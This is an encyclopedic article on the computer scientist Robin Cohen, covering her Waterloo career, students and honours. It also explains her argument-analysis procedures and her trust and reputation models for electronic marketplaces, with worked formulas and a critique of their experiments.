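# Robin Cohen: a career in artificial intelligence, from the University of Toronto to the University of Waterloo

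## Career, students and honours

Robin Cohen is a computer scientist who works on artificial intelligence at the University of Waterloo in Ontario, Canada. She joined Waterloo in 1984, a year after finishing her doctorate at the University of Toronto, and has been a full professor there since 1998. In her early research, she studied how a computer could follow an argument put in ordinary language. She then turned to programs that adapt to their users and, from the early 2000s, to how software agents can decide which other programs or people to trust. Since the 2010s she has also written about the ethics of AI and about what makes people trust it.

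### Research fields

Computational linguistics is the study of how computers can process human language. Within this field, Cohen worked on argument understanding, which means identifying which statements in an argument support which others, before judging whether the argument is convincing. Someone who says "Take the train, the highway is closed and parking costs a fortune" has made one recommendation and given two reasons for it, though no word marks which is which. A program needs a procedure to make this distinction, which people make without noticing.

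User modelling means building a representation of what a system's user knows, wants or prefers, so that the system can adapt to that person. A medical advice program, for instance, might explain a diagnosis differently to a nurse than to a patient. The field took shape in the mid-1980s. Cohen was one of its founding members, according to *Robin Cohen*, a prize citation from CS-Can | Info-Can, the society that represents academic computer science in Canada. The society also credits the field with ideas fundamental to search engines and to the recommender systems of online shops.

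In this literature, an agent is a program or person that makes decisions and acts independently. A multiagent system is a group of interacting agents, such as a marketplace of automated buyers and sellers. A buyer in such a market constantly meets sellers it has never dealt with. Trust modelling is the attempt to estimate how far an agent can be relied on, using its past behaviour and others' reports. A reputation is an estimate pooled from the reports of many others. The agents who supply the reports, called advisors, may have reasons to mislead. For example, an advisor might praise a bad seller who is a friend or criticise a good one who is a competitor, so the buyer has to judge the advisors as well.

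*Robin Cohen*, a University of Waterloo faculty profile from around 2010, gives three settings in which she was then applying these methods. They were buyers' reviews in online commerce, drivers' reports of traffic conditions, and home healthcare, where a caregiver alone in a patient's house may depend on advice that other caregivers have left in a tutoring system. In each setting, a probabilistic method uses past results to predict how reliable the next report will be.

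Trusted AI, the most recent of her interests, is the research aim of building AI systems that people have good reason to rely on.

### Posts at Waterloo

Cohen earned an honours BA in mathematics from McGill University in 1975, then an MSc in 1977 and a PhD in 1983 from the University of Toronto, according to the staff directory in the University of Waterloo's *Contacts*. Raymond Perrault supervised her doctorate, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Robin Cohen*. The BA left room for arts courses alongside mathematics, and she has said that some of her interests still have "a bit of an arts bent". In two of the undergraduate courses she has taught, on management information systems and on the social implications of computing, students write essays and take part in discussions instead of writing programs as they would in most computer science courses.

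She came to Waterloo as a research assistant professor in 1984, became an assistant professor in 1986 and an associate professor in 1990, and reached full professor in 1998. These dates come from *Robin Cohen*, the University of Waterloo page where she keeps her academic record. The university lists her as a professor in its David R. Cheriton School of Computer Science.

Cohen's first administrative post was as the School's graduate recruiting officer, from 2001 to 2002. She was then twice an associate dean of the Faculty of Mathematics, which includes computer science at Waterloo, for graduate studies and research from 2002 to 2005 and for research from 2011 to 2014. From 2009 to 2012 she also directed a double degree in business administration and computer science, which Waterloo runs with neighbouring Wilfrid Laurier University. As director she ran the new programme day to day, promoted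 it outside the university and coordinated the two administrations. CS-Can's citation describes her as "reaching the highest levels of administration at her university", which is generous for two associate deanships, though the workload was substantial. It does not seem to have slowed her supervision, since 11 of the 44 theses she has supervised to completion date from 2009 to 2014, when she always held at least one of these posts.

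### Students

By July 2026 Cohen had supervised 25 master's and 19 doctoral students to completion, along with two postdoctoral researchers, and was supervising five current master's students and two current doctoral students. Five people completed both degrees with her, so the 44 completed theses have 39 authors.

The titles of her students' theses roughly show how her own research interests changed. The theses of the 1980s and early 1990s are about arguments, explanations and plan recognition, which means inferring what someone is trying to do from what they have said or done. Around 2000 the subject becomes cooperation between a program and its user, including when the program should hand a decision back to a person. Trust or reputation appears in eight titles, dated from 2003 to 2020. A smaller group from 2010 to 2014 deals with how hospitals can assign scarce staff and equipment when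 emergencies keep arriving. The newest theses use transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, to analyse social media and medical images.

Two of Cohen's students wrote master's theses on much the same problem 37 years apart, although the technology had changed almost completely. In 1986 Peter van Beek wrote about fitting the explanations of an expert system, a program that gives advice from stored specialist knowledge, to the individual user. In 2023 Owen Chambers wrote about fitting explanations of AI systems to users' psychological profiles.

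Van Beek was Cohen's first master's student and her first doctoral student. He joined the University of Alberta after his PhD in 1990 and returned to Waterloo ten years later. He became known for his work in constraint programming, where the programmer states the conditions a solution must meet and the computer searches for one. He edited the field's journal, *Constraints*, from 2005 to 2009, and later became associate director of the Cheriton School and co-director of the university's AI institute, according to the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Association (CAIAC) in *Dr. Peter van Beek*. He now describes himself in *Expert profile* as professor emeritus and adjunct professor, while Cohen has not yet retired.

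Thomas Tran finished his doctorate in 2003 with a thesis on how buyers and sellers in an electronic market can learn from reputation whom to deal with. He stayed at Waterloo for a year as a postdoctoral fellow and joined the University of Ottawa in 2004, where he is now a full professor. He still studies trust and reputation, and by December 2024 he had supervised 41 graduate students, according to the University of Ottawa's *Biography*.

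Jie Zhang, who finished in 2009, also worked on electronic markets, studying how to give participants a reason to report honestly. He joined Nanyang Technological University in Singapore as an assistant professor and now leads its Artificial Intelligence Group. The university's *Dr. Jie Zhang* describes his field as user modelling, which includes modelling both users' preferences and the reliability, capability and honesty of those they deal with. By that description, trust modelling is a branch of user modelling, so the largest change in Cohen's career looks less abrupt than the names of the fields suggest.

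Two other students moved further from Cohen's own topics. Aaditeshwar Seth took his PhD in 2008 under Cohen and the networking researcher S. Keshav, with a thesis on recommending items in participatory media, where the audience also supplies the content. According to VoxDev's *Aaditeshwar Seth*, he joined the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi in 2009 and co-founded Gram Vaani, a social enterprise, the same year. His research group there studies computing for development, including ways for people with limited literacy to share information. Hadi Hosseini's 2016 thesis, which Cohen supervised with Kate Larson, is about assigning things to people who can rank their options but put no numbers on them, and about their incentives to misreport the rankings. Hosseini lists his current posts in *Hadi Hosseini* as associate professor at Penn State University and president of IFAAMAS, the foundation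 behind the main international conference on multiagent systems.

When CAIAC wrote its short biography *Dr. Robin Cohen*, seven of Cohen's students held faculty posts and others had gone to companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and IBM.

Official accounts of the students' prizes differ. CAIAC credits two students with the Governor General's Gold Medal, which goes to Waterloo's top doctoral graduate, and two with the university's Alumni Gold Medal. Cohen's thesis list is the better source because it names the winner of each prize. It lists Tran as the winner of the Governor General's medal and four students as winners of the Alumni Gold Medal: Zhang for his doctorate, and Michael Cheng, Reid Kerr and John Doucette for their master's degrees. Chris Micacchi, Kevin Regan and Doucette won the Faculty of Mathematics award for the top student at their level. Doucette won it for his PhD, which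 also earned him CAIAC's doctoral dissertation award. The second Governor General's medal in CAIAC's count is probably Zhang's Alumni medal, since Cohen's list describes both as prizes for the top PhD student at Waterloo.

Those nine awards went to seven people. The list also includes a few awards of a different kind. For example, Michael Cormier won a faculty prize for the best graduate research paper in 2018, and Liam Hebert received a national scholarship in 2025.

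Accounts of how Cohen supervises come mainly from letters supporting her nomination for an award. The University of Waterloo's *Robin Cohen*, which summarises the nominations for her 2009 supervision prize, gives specific examples. She takes notes at meetings so that the next one can continue from the same point. She arranges for her students to meet professors from other universities at conferences, helps with scholarship applications, and sets up career meetings with large technology companies. By 2009 she had written more than eighty papers with her students. More recently she has also mentored a large group of undergraduate research assistants working on trust modelling.

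### Service to the field

Cohen helped run conferences in her research fields, usually some years after she had entered them. She co-chaired the User Modeling Conference in 1992, one of the first in its series, and the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Conference in 2002. At UMAP, the later conference on user modelling and personalization, she co-chaired the 2012 doctoral consortium, where PhD students present unfinished work to senior researchers. She also co-chaired the trust workshop at AAMAS, the multiagent conference that Hosseini's foundation oversees, in 2014, 2016, 2018 and 2019.

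She has served on the editorial boards of *Computational Linguistics*, *Computational Intelligence* and *User Modeling and User-Adapted Interaction*. CS-Can | Info-Can credits her with an active part in founding the first journal devoted to user modelling. She has also reviewed papers for the programme committees of AAAI and IJCAI, the two large general AI conferences, including their newer tracks on AI's effects on society.

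### Honours

In 2018 the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Association (CAIAC) gave Cohen its Lifetime Achievement Award. The award is the association's highest honour and recognizes a whole career of research. Nominees need at least 25 years in academic work after the doctorate. She was the first woman to receive it, according to the University of Waterloo's *Professor Robin Cohen receives Lifetime Achievement Award from Canadian Artificial Intelligence Association* (2018). The other three winners that year were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, central figures in deep learning, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning. The next woman listed in CAIAC's *Lifetime Achievement Award* is Sheila McIlraith of Toronto, who won in 2024. Cohen also became a Fellow of the association in 2018. Fellows are appointed for life and occasionally advise the association's executive on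 awards and conference chairs.

Van Beek wrote one of the nomination letters, in which he counted more than 235 refereed publications, over 180 of them conference and workshop papers, and described "deep contributions" to areas from computational linguistics to electronic marketplaces. Gordon McCalla, an emeritus professor at the University of Saskatchewan, praised her for recognizing early that a new area would matter, often one that had grown out of her previous work. Both men were supporting her nomination, and one was her former student. The publication count is a matter of record, and McCalla's remark about one area growing out of another fits the sequence of thesis titles, but his claim that she was early would have to be checked against the papers.

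Cohen received a second lifetime award, for 2022, from CS-Can, which has given such prizes every year since 2014 for research, teaching and service together. The University of Waterloo announced it on 18 May 2023 in *Robin Cohen receives 2022 Lifetime Achievement Award in Computer Science* (2023), and Cohen lists it under 2023. The citation describes her as a role model for women in Canadian computer science for more than 35 years and emphasizes her students' prizes.

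At Waterloo, Cohen held a faculty fellowship from 2002 to 2005 and a Cheriton Fellowship from 2010 to 2013. In 2014 she became a Senior Member of AAAI, the international AI association that runs the conference of the same name. Most of her other honours are for teaching. She won the Faculty of Mathematics Award for Distinction in Teaching in 2008 and the university's Award for Excellence in Graduate Supervision in 2009. In 2019 she received the Distinguished Teacher Award, the university's most prestigious teaching honour according to the University of Waterloo's *Professor Robin Cohen receives 2019 Distinguished Teacher Award* (2019). The university Senate has given the award since 1976. Cohen was the first winner from computer science since 1978 and the first woman from the Faculty of Mathematics to win, according to the University of Waterloo's *Eight Cheriton School of Computer Science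 faculty members receive 2021 Outstanding Performance* (2022). She also shared an award for outstanding performance in 2021 with seven colleagues.

Cohen's latest honour is the 2024 Excellence in Online Teaching Award, which Waterloo announced in May 2025 and she lists under 2025. Students in her graduate course on trust modelling, explainability and online social networks nominated her, and the selectors shortlisted her from 161 submissions. According to the University of Waterloo's *Robin Cohen receives 2024 Excellence in Online Teaching Award* (2025), students worked on problems in small video groups, heard guest speakers from as far away as California, and received detailed comments after every talk they gave. One student said those comments helped them get an internship at Microsoft.

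## Teaching a computer to follow an argument, 1977–1987

According to CS-Can, Cohen began working on arguments in the late 1970s, as a graduate student in Toronto. She continued for about ten years. In 1981 she published procedures for finding an argument's structure. She finished her thesis, *A Computational Model for the Analysis of Arguments*, in 1983, and in 1984 published a paper on the words speakers use to signal structure. She then combined this work in a journal article.

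In her 1987 article *Analyzing the Structure of Argumentative Discourse*, Cohen describes a speaker trying to convince a hearer who only listens. The computer plays the hearer, and has to find the argument's structure before it can judge the argument or reply.

Programs that read stories could rely on stock situations. In a story about a restaurant meal, for example, a program can expect an order, some food and a bill. The content of an argument is harder to predict because a speaker may bring up anything. But an argument has a goal, and its statements have to connect in some way to an overall claim. Cohen's idea was to have the program expect a certain structure instead of particular content. A group at Yale was already drawing graphs of two-sided arguments to choose the best reply. In Cohen's view, that work gave little insight into how a hearer detects the speaker's points.

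### Claims, evidence and the order of statements

The program outputs a tree, with each claim above the statements that support it. One statement is evidence for another if some rule of inference leads from the first to the second. If A supports B and B supports C, then A also supports C.

For each new statement, Cohen separated the question of where in the tree it might fit from the question of whether it supports the statement above it. She gave the second question to a component called the evidence oracle, which takes two statements and returns yes or no. This let her study the first question by itself.

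Some speakers always state a claim before its evidence, which Cohen calls pre-order. To follow them, the program tests whether each new statement is evidence for the previous one, then for the claim above that, and so on up the tree. Other speakers give the evidence before the claim, which is post-order. For these speakers, the program keeps finished pieces of the argument in a stack. When a new statement arrives, the program takes pieces off the top for as long as they support it.

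Real speakers mix the two, so Cohen combined the procedures into a hybrid. The program keeps a pointer to the lowest statement that can still receive evidence. It tests whether the new statement is evidence for that one and, if not, moves the pointer up a level and tries again. Once it finds a place, it checks whether the evidence already there, starting with the most recent, belongs under the new statement instead. An empty "dummy root" at the top accepts everything, so the first statement can be placed under it.

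Cohen's example has five sentences. The table follows the procedure through them, leaving out the automatic test against the dummy root.

| New statement | Tests, in order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Jones would make a good president | None | Top of the tree |
| 2. He has lots of experience | Is 2 evidence for 1? Yes | 2 goes under 1 |
| 3. He's been on the board 10 years | Is 3 evidence for 2? Yes | 3 goes under 2 |
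| 4. And he's refused bribes | Is 4 evidence for 3? No. For 2? No. For 1? Yes. Is 2 evidence for 4? No | 4 goes under 1 |
| 5. So he's honest | Is 5 evidence for 4? No. For 1? Yes. Is 4 evidence for 5? Yes. Is 2 evidence for 5? No | 5 goes under 1, and 4 moves under 5 |

The re-attachment happens in the last row. When the program processes the sentence saying that Jones refused bribes, nobody has yet mentioned honesty, so it records the refusal as a direct reason to make him president. The fifth sentence then supplies honesty as the missing step. The first placement was incomplete but not wrong, since the refusal still supports making him president, though indirectly. This matters because Cohen wanted to model a listener, who cannot go back and reinterpret what was said earlier.

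The table contains ten tests, two more than Cohen's own trace, which skips the failed tests of statement 2 as evidence. Testing every ordered pair of five statements would take 20 tests, so the procedure saves only half here, but the saving grows quickly with length. Once the pointer has moved up past a statement, that statement can receive no more evidence, so the program passes each one only once. Each statement therefore adds at most four tests: one when the pointer passes it, one when it moves to a new parent, one that first finds it a parent, and one failed check for re-attachment. Cohen calls the procedure linear because of this limit. An argument of 100 statements needs at most 400 tests, while a program that tries every pair needs 9,900.

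She restricted the search mainly to keep the program from accepting incoherent arguments, rather than to make it faster. Her example argues that a baseball manager, Yogi, should lose his job because he got involved in drug deals with his players, even though he made some shrewd signings. She then shuffles the sentences, so that "Yogi hired a .400 hitter" comes just before the remark that this is inexcusable for a manager. Because the oracle's answers do not depend on the order of the sentences, a program that tested every pair would build the same tree from both versions and accept as coherent an argument that would baffle a listener.

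The argument is good, but the hybrid procedure as printed does not fully support it. The procedure has no step that rejects anything, and it attaches any statement that fits nowhere else to the dummy root. Cohen does not trace the shuffled version. To reject it, a program would need at least one further check, such as whether a single overall claim remains at the top when the speaker stops.

### Clue words

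Speakers often say outright how their statements connect, using what Cohen calls clue words. Some signal a return to an earlier point. If a speaker complains about a city, goes into detail about its parks, and then says "Returning to city problems", the program attaches the next complaint to the city without first testing it against the parks.

The other kind is the connective. Cohen started with the categories in a standard English grammar and merged those that had similar meanings and needed the same treatment, leaving six classes. Each class gives the program a default reading of the new statement.

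| Class | Example | Default reading |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel | "Second" | The new statement and an earlier one support the same claim |
| Inference | "As a result" | An earlier statement supports the new one |
| Detail | "In particular" | The new statement supports an earlier one |
| Summary | "In sum" | Several earlier statements support the new one |
| Reformulation | "In other words" | The new statement and an earlier one support each other |
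| Contrast | "On the other hand" | The two bear on the same claim, or the new one bears on the earlier one |

These readings can save the program work. Suppose a speaker says that the city is in serious trouble, that there are fires, that three separate blazes have broken out, and then, "In addition, a tornado is passing through". "In addition" belongs to the parallel class, so the program doesn't need to test the tornado as evidence for the three blazes. But the defaults can be wrong. "Then" can also mean either "next" or "as a result", and the program has to decide which before it can apply a rule.

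Cohen's more original question was when a speaker has to use a clue. She answered that clues are necessary when the order of statements breaks the hybrid rules. For example, a speaker might complain about the parks, then the highways, and then say that the grass is dying, before concluding that the city is in sad shape. A hearer will count the grass as a separate complaint about the city, because that reading takes the least effort. A speaker who meant it as a further complaint about the parks has to use a clue to show this.

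Clues cannot make every ordering easy to follow, and Cohen doubted that any number of them would fix the shuffled Yogi argument. Her thesis allows three kinds of exception. In the first, the speaker lists several claims and then goes back to support each in turn. In the second, a single statement supports several claims at once. In the third, a claim has evidence both before and after it, which is common enough in ordinary speech that treating it as an exception looks like a weakness. If the speaker in the Jones example went on to say that Jones once returned a lost wallet, the hybrid procedure would treat this as evidence for the claim about the presidency, not the one about honesty, because it does not add to a claim that already has its evidence.

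### The evidence oracle

The oracle's task is the hardest, because people leave out most of their premises. Someone who says "Joey is a shark, so he is dangerous" relies on the hearer to supply the general premise that sharks are dangerous. Cohen proposed that the oracle find the missing premise and return yes if the speaker could plausibly expect the hearer to accept it. For "Joey likes to tap dance, he is a shark", the missing premise would be that all sharks like tap dancing. The speaker could not plausibly expect the hearer to accept that, so the oracle returns no.

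The program is designed to recover the argument the speaker intended, whether or not the hearer agrees with the premise. If it recognized only reasons the hearer already accepted, it could hardly follow an opponent's argument.

Cohen suggested four places to look for the premise. The oracle can search the knowledge that speaker and hearer share, then the hearer's own beliefs for a looser version of the premise. Failing that, it can consult a model of the speaker's beliefs or consider what a hypothetical person might reasonably think. The looser versions are needed because everyday generalizations are rarely strict. A speaker who predicts that Bilandic will win because he is the party machine's candidate probably believes that most such candidates win. The prediction follows logically only if all of them win, so the hearer has to treat that stronger rule as a reasonable generalization from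 known cases.

She also proposed using mutual belief, meaning what both sides know they both accept, to rule out some tests in advance. If both already believe a statement, it cannot be the claim, and if both believe it is false, it cannot be evidence.

None of this amounts to a working oracle, and Cohen acknowledges that her theory of evidence describes the problems "rather than offering solutions". This qualifies the result about speed, because the procedure limits the number of questions put to the oracle, but nobody knew how long each answer would take or how a program would judge plausibility at all.

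For the thesis, Cohen worked through her examples by hand, without a program, drawing on rhetoric textbooks and letters to newspapers. In these simulations, the first two places to look were enough for most of the tests. This is encouraging, but a person doing the oracle's work brings a lifetime of background knowledge to it. In 1986 T. Smedley at Waterloo wrote a first implementation in the programming language Prolog. It ran the reading procedures and prompted its user for the oracle's answers. The part that would interpret clue words was still future work in 1987, when Cohen suggested a department store's complaint bureau as a possible application.

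### Grosz and Sidner

CAIAC credits the publications from Cohen's thesis with influencing the "seminal work of Grosz and Sidner on discourse structures". *Attention, Intentions, and the Structure of Discourse* (1986), which sets out Barbara Grosz and Candace Sidner's general theory of conversation and text, partly supports this. It cites the thesis several times. The first of its two main examples, a warning to parents about the movies from a 1917 rhetoric textbook, is one that Cohen had used, and Grosz and Sidner keep her division of it into 16 numbered clauses. They also note that she had made a claim similar to one of theirs, that the more a speaker spells out, the less the hearer has to infer.

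Mostly, though, Grosz and Sidner cite Cohen to disagree with her. Her single tree records both how statements group together and what the speaker is using them for. Grosz and Sidner separate these and add a third structure for what the participants are paying attention to at each moment. This helps with interruptions. If someone telling a story about groceries breaks off to shout at the children, the shout occurs in the middle of the story but has no part in its purpose, so a single tree has no good place for it. In Grosz and Sidner's account, attention moves to the children and back while the purpose of the story stays the same.

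Their theory also has a relation called "supports", which is close to Cohen's evidence relation. In both, the hearer has to fill in what the speaker omits. They do not attribute the relation to her, and they present the theory as a development of work on attention and intention, much of it their own. Cohen's thesis gave them an example to analyse and a position to argue against, so it did influence them, but more narrowly than the association's wording suggests. They also had a personal link to Cohen through Ray Perrault, whom both papers acknowledge, in her case for the "initial supervision" of her research.

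The two works conflict on at least one point. Under Cohen's rule about mutual belief, a statement that both sides already accept cannot be a claim. Grosz and Sidner point out that a speaker may argue for something the hearer already believes, to provide a better reason for believing it. They seem to be right, since a teacher may prove a theorem that students already find obvious.

Cohen replied in 1987 that Grosz and Sidner had no systematic way of interpreting clue words and said little about when speakers need them. The first complaint is a little harsh, since their paper sorts such phrases by the kind of change they signal. The second is fair, because Grosz and Sidner admit that they have no rules for when the phrases are necessary.

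The task is now called argument mining, and at least one paper in the field, *Here's My Point* by Peter Potash, Alexey Romanov and Anna Rumshisky, cites Cohen's 1987 article. In *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026), Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues use a large language model in several stages to turn ordinary text into a graph of premises and conclusions, linked by support or attack. Language models have the broad background knowledge that Cohen's oracle lacked, though *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) still lists unstated premises as a difficulty.

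## From modelling users to modelling trust, 1986–2022

To follow an argument, Cohen's program sometimes needed a model of what the speaker believed. A program that gives advice needs a similar model of the person it advises. Peter van Beek, who wrote his 1986 thesis on fitting explanations to the user, wrote with Cohen in the early 1990s about users whose plans are ambiguous. For example, a student who asks whether a course is full may want to take it or to avoid a crowd. The program can guess, answer for both cases, or ask. Asking is the most reliable option, but users soon tire of it if the program asks about everything.

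### When to interrupt a person

Michael Fleming worked on this problem with Cohen at Waterloo. In their 1998 paper *Interactive Interface Agents as Recommender Systems*, they proposed an assistant that could ask its user for more input, and illustrated it with examples from email. One aim was to increase the user's trust in the assistant, so trust first came into this work as a person's trust in a program.

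Their 2001 paper, *A User Modeling Approach to Determining System Initiative in Mixed-Initiative AI Systems*, is about programs that share a task with a person. It treats the decision to ask as a matter of costs and benefits. The program should ask when

expected benefit of asking > expected cost of asking

The benefit of asking the user a question depends on whether the user would understand it, knows the answer and is willing to give it. The drawbacks include bothering the user.

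Fleming's *The use of increasingly specific user models* shows how to estimate the first of these, the chance that the user knows the answer. In his example, the program has no data yet on a particular user, but it classes that user as mostly one type (0.9) with some traits of another (0.1). It gives a weight of 0.8 to the estimate for those types and 0.2 to the estimate for users in general. If the chance of knowing the answer is 0.7 for the first type, 0.9 for the second and 0.8 for users in general, the combined estimate is 0.8 × (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.9) + 0.2 × 0.8, or about 0.74.

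If an answer would be worth 10 units to the task and the expected benefit of asking is 7.4, the program should ask when the burden of interrupting the user is 5. It should not ask if the user is busy and the burden rises to 8.

The program also counts how often it has asked each user a question and how often the user answered. As the counts grow, it relies less on the stereotypes and more on the individual's own record, until that record outweighs everything else. Zhang and Cohen's 2008 trust model shifts weight in much the same way, and Fleming himself suggested that a similar model could weigh the contributions of many users or agents.

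With many agents, the bother adds up, because each of them may interrupt the same person. A later version of the model therefore gives every user a proxy, a program that tracks all the requests. Jung (2010) adapted the approach to hospital emergency rooms in *Reasoning about Benefits and Costs of Interaction with Users*. There, the program must choose which member of staff to ask. Jung added each person's lack of expertise and the urgency of each task to the model, and had the program update its estimates periodically as conditions changed. In 2011, Cohen, Jung and colleagues combined these versions in *A user modeling approach for reasoning about interaction sensitive to bother*.

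### Buyers that learn

All of this work assumes that the person who answers is trying to help, an assumption that fails in a market. From 2002 to 2004, Thomas Tran and Cohen published a series of papers on automated buyers and sellers that use reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and learns to choose those that have produced good results. Buyers learn which sellers to choose, guided by the sellers' reputations. Sellers can learn too, and in one of the 2004 papers they could adjust the quality of their goods.

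A buyer that learns only from its own purchases has to buy from each bad seller before it can avoid them. This is expensive in a large market, so it helps to ask other buyers for advice. But their reports can mislead for several reasons, three of which appear in the title of a 2006 paper by Kevin Regan, Pascal Poupart and Cohen, *Bayesian Reputation Modeling in E-Marketplaces Sensitive to Subjectivity, Deception and Change*. The advisor may have different tastes, may be lying, or may be describing a seller that has since changed. A Bayesian model starts with a probability for each possibility and revises it as reports come in. In principle, this lets a buyer use even a biased report. For instance, a lukewarm review from an advisor known to be fussy counts in the seller's favour.

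### Zhang and Cohen's model of advisors

Zhang and Cohen (2008), in *Evaluating the trustworthiness of advice about seller agents in e-marketplaces*, took a simpler approach. Their model gives each advisor a trust score between 0 and 1, and the buyer gives less weight to reports from advisors with low scores. The model has to handle both false praise of sellers, known as ballot stuffing, and false criticism, known as bad-mouthing.

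One earlier method threw out the higher of two clusters of ratings, which does nothing about unfairly low ratings. Another threw out ratings that disagreed with the majority, which works only if most ratings are honest.

Ratings in the model are either 1 (the seller is reputable) or 0 (it is not). The buyer first looks for sellers that both it and the advisor have rated. It pairs its latest rating in a short period with the advisor's last rating before it in the same period, so that a change in the seller's behaviour does not look like a lie. Using only one rating per period also stops an advisor from gaining influence by sending the same rating hundreds of times. The advisor's private reputation is then

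private reputation = (agreements + 1) / (pairs + 2)

The added 1 and 2 set the score to one half when there is no evidence, and keep it from reaching 0 or 1 after a single pair. The score is the expected value of a beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about the chance of a yes-or-no event.

A buyer may share few sellers with a given advisor. The model therefore also uses a public reputation, which a central server works out by comparing each of the advisor's ratings with what the majority said about that seller at the time:

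public reputation = (ratings that matched the majority + 1) / (all ratings + 2)

The buyer combines the two:

trust = weight × private reputation + (1 − weight) × public reputation

The weight is the number of pairs the buyer has, divided by the number it needs to be confident in its private score. Once it has enough pairs, the weight stays at 1 and the public score no longer counts. The number needed comes from the Chernoff bound, a result in probability theory about how far an observed average is likely to be from the true one:

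pairs needed = −ln((1 − γ) / 2) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest error the buyer will accept, and γ is the required confidence that the error is no larger than ε. With ε = 0.17 and γ = 0.8, the buyer needs about 40 pairs.

If this buyer has 10 pairs with an advisor and they agree in 8, the private reputation is (8 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 0.75 and its weight is 10/40 = 0.25. If the advisor's public reputation is 0.6, trust is 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.6375. If they agreed in 32 of 40 pairs, the rate of agreement would be the same, but the private reputation would be 33/42, or about 0.79, and the buyer would ignore the public reputation.

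#### From advisors to sellers

The buyer scores sellers in a similar way. It combines its own ratings of the seller with those of its advisors, and relies on the advisors less as its own experience grows. It gives older ratings less weight, using a forgetting rate that the designer chooses, and discounts each advisor's ratings according to that advisor's trust score. A single rating from the advisor with a score of 0.6375 would count as about 0.54 of a rating.

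In Zhang and Cohen's example, a buyer who has never dealt with a seller consults two advisors. The first, with a trust score of 0.95, reports that the seller was bad in the last three periods and good in the two before. The second, with a trust score of 0.506, reports that the seller was good in all five periods. Counting both advisors equally gives the seller a score of 0.636, while weighting them by trust gives 0.529. Zhang and Cohen assume that the seller is honest almost half the time, so the weighted score is closer to the seller's actual behaviour.

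The buyer drops a third advisor, whose score is 0.05, because that advisor contradicted it in all 15 of their pairs. This wastes information, because when only two ratings are possible, an advisor who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, as long as the buyer knows to reverse the advice. A score that only measures how much weight to give an advisor cannot represent this reversal, though a Bayesian model can in principle learn it.

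#### When most advisors lie

The private score matters most when the majority of advisors are dishonest, because liars then get high public scores. Zhang and Cohen give the example of an honest advisor who agreed with the buyer in all 15 pairs and a liar who agreed in none. Because most other advisors are also lying, the honest advisor has a public reputation of 0.04 and the liar has 0.96. The table gives their trust scores at three levels of accepted error, with confidence set at 80%.

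| Accepted error | Pairs needed | Weight on private score | Trust in honest advisor | Trust in liar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 115 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 0.20 | 29 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 0.25 | 19 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Zhang and Cohen take this as a sign that the model is robust, since it can adjust by relying more on private evidence. But in the first row the model fails badly. The adjustment comes from the accepted error, which someone has to set in advance, and the buyer with the strictest standard of evidence believes the liar. That buyer has been contradicted in all 15 pairs but still follows the majority, because its standard requires 115 pairs. A buyer that does not know whether the majority is honest has no obvious way to choose the accepted error.

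#### The experiments

The simulations are more favourable. The main one had 100 sellers, 80 advisors and one buyer, and the buyer and each advisor rated 80 sellers picked at random. When 24 of the advisors were dishonest, both the full model and a version using only public reputation lowered an advisor's score as its share of unfair ratings rose. When 48 were dishonest, the full model still did so, but the public version began to raise the score once more than 60% of the dishonest advisors' ratings were unfair.

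The same pattern held for sellers. Zhang and Cohen had the buyer consult its ten most trusted advisors about sellers that cheated with probabilities from 0 to 0.9. With 60% of advisors dishonest, the full model still gave the lowest scores to the sellers that cheated most, while the public version scored sellers higher the more they cheated.

These results support the use of private evidence, but the buyer in the simulation has an unusual amount of it. Two parties who each rate 80 of 100 sellers will have rated about 64 of the same ones, while in a large online market a buyer and a stranger may have none in common. In a smaller experiment, though, a buyer that had rated only 10 of the 100 sellers still gave an advisor a lower score when more of the advisor's ratings were unfair.

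Zhang and Cohen also tested markets of up to 500 sellers, found that an advisor's score hardly changed, and concluded that the model scales. However, the test could hardly have detected a loss of information, because the advisor was unfair half the time. Its score should therefore be near one half, which is also what the private formula gives with no evidence.

The 2008 paper compares the model only with its own public component and leaves comparison with rival systems to later work. Zhang tested the model further in *Extensive Experimental Validation of a Personalized Approach for Coping with Unfair Ratings* (2011). A 2013 paper by Joshua Gorner, Zhang and Cohen examined how many advisors to consult, a question also left open in 2008.

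#### Rewards for honesty

A trust score limits the damage a dishonest advisor can do, but it gives advisors no reason to report honestly, or to report at all. In a mechanism that Zhang and Cohen published in 2007, buyers choose the most trustworthy other buyers as their neighbours and ask them for advice. According to the University of Waterloo's *Research Interests*, sellers reward advisors whom many other buyers have accepted into their networks. Sellers have a reason to do this because a satisfied customer with many listeners is good advertising. Advisors have a reason to be honest because if they lied, they would lose their listeners and therefore the rewards.

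The scheme is clever because it needs no money from outside the market to reward honesty. But if the reward is a better product or a lower price, popular advisors get a better deal than ordinary buyers do, and their honest reports will make the seller look better than it is for everyone else. An ordinary buyer whose own ratings disagree with theirs might then judge them unreliable, although they told the truth.

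In *A Framework for Trust Modeling in Multiagent Electronic Marketplaces* (2013), Zhang and Cohen combined their method for scoring advisors with limits on sellers' bids for a buyer's business.

### Deliberate cheating

*Smart cheaters do prosper*, which Kerr (2008) presented at a Waterloo seminar and published with Cohen in 2009, reported that trust systems from the research literature failed against sellers that cheated deliberately. Kerr concluded that designers have to treat security as a central goal from the start.

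Designers had often tested their systems against simple agents that cheat at random. The dishonest advisors in Zhang and Cohen's simulations are roughly like this, because the experimenter fixes their share of unfair ratings and they do not respond to the scores they receive. Good results in such a test show that a system copes with unreliable agents, which is easier than coping with an opponent who is trying to beat it.

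Kerr and Cohen then built a common testbed, TREET (Trust and Reputation Experimentation and Evaluation Testbed), and described it in a 2010 journal article. It is meant to measure the performance of any trust or reputation system. A common testbed is useful because designers who write their own tests can, even unintentionally, choose conditions that suit their designs.

Kerr and Cohen then studied how to detect collusion. Scoring each agent individually can miss a group whose members treat each other well and everyone else badly, so they looked for clusters of agents that benefit each other and avoid harming each other.

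### Social networks and misinformation

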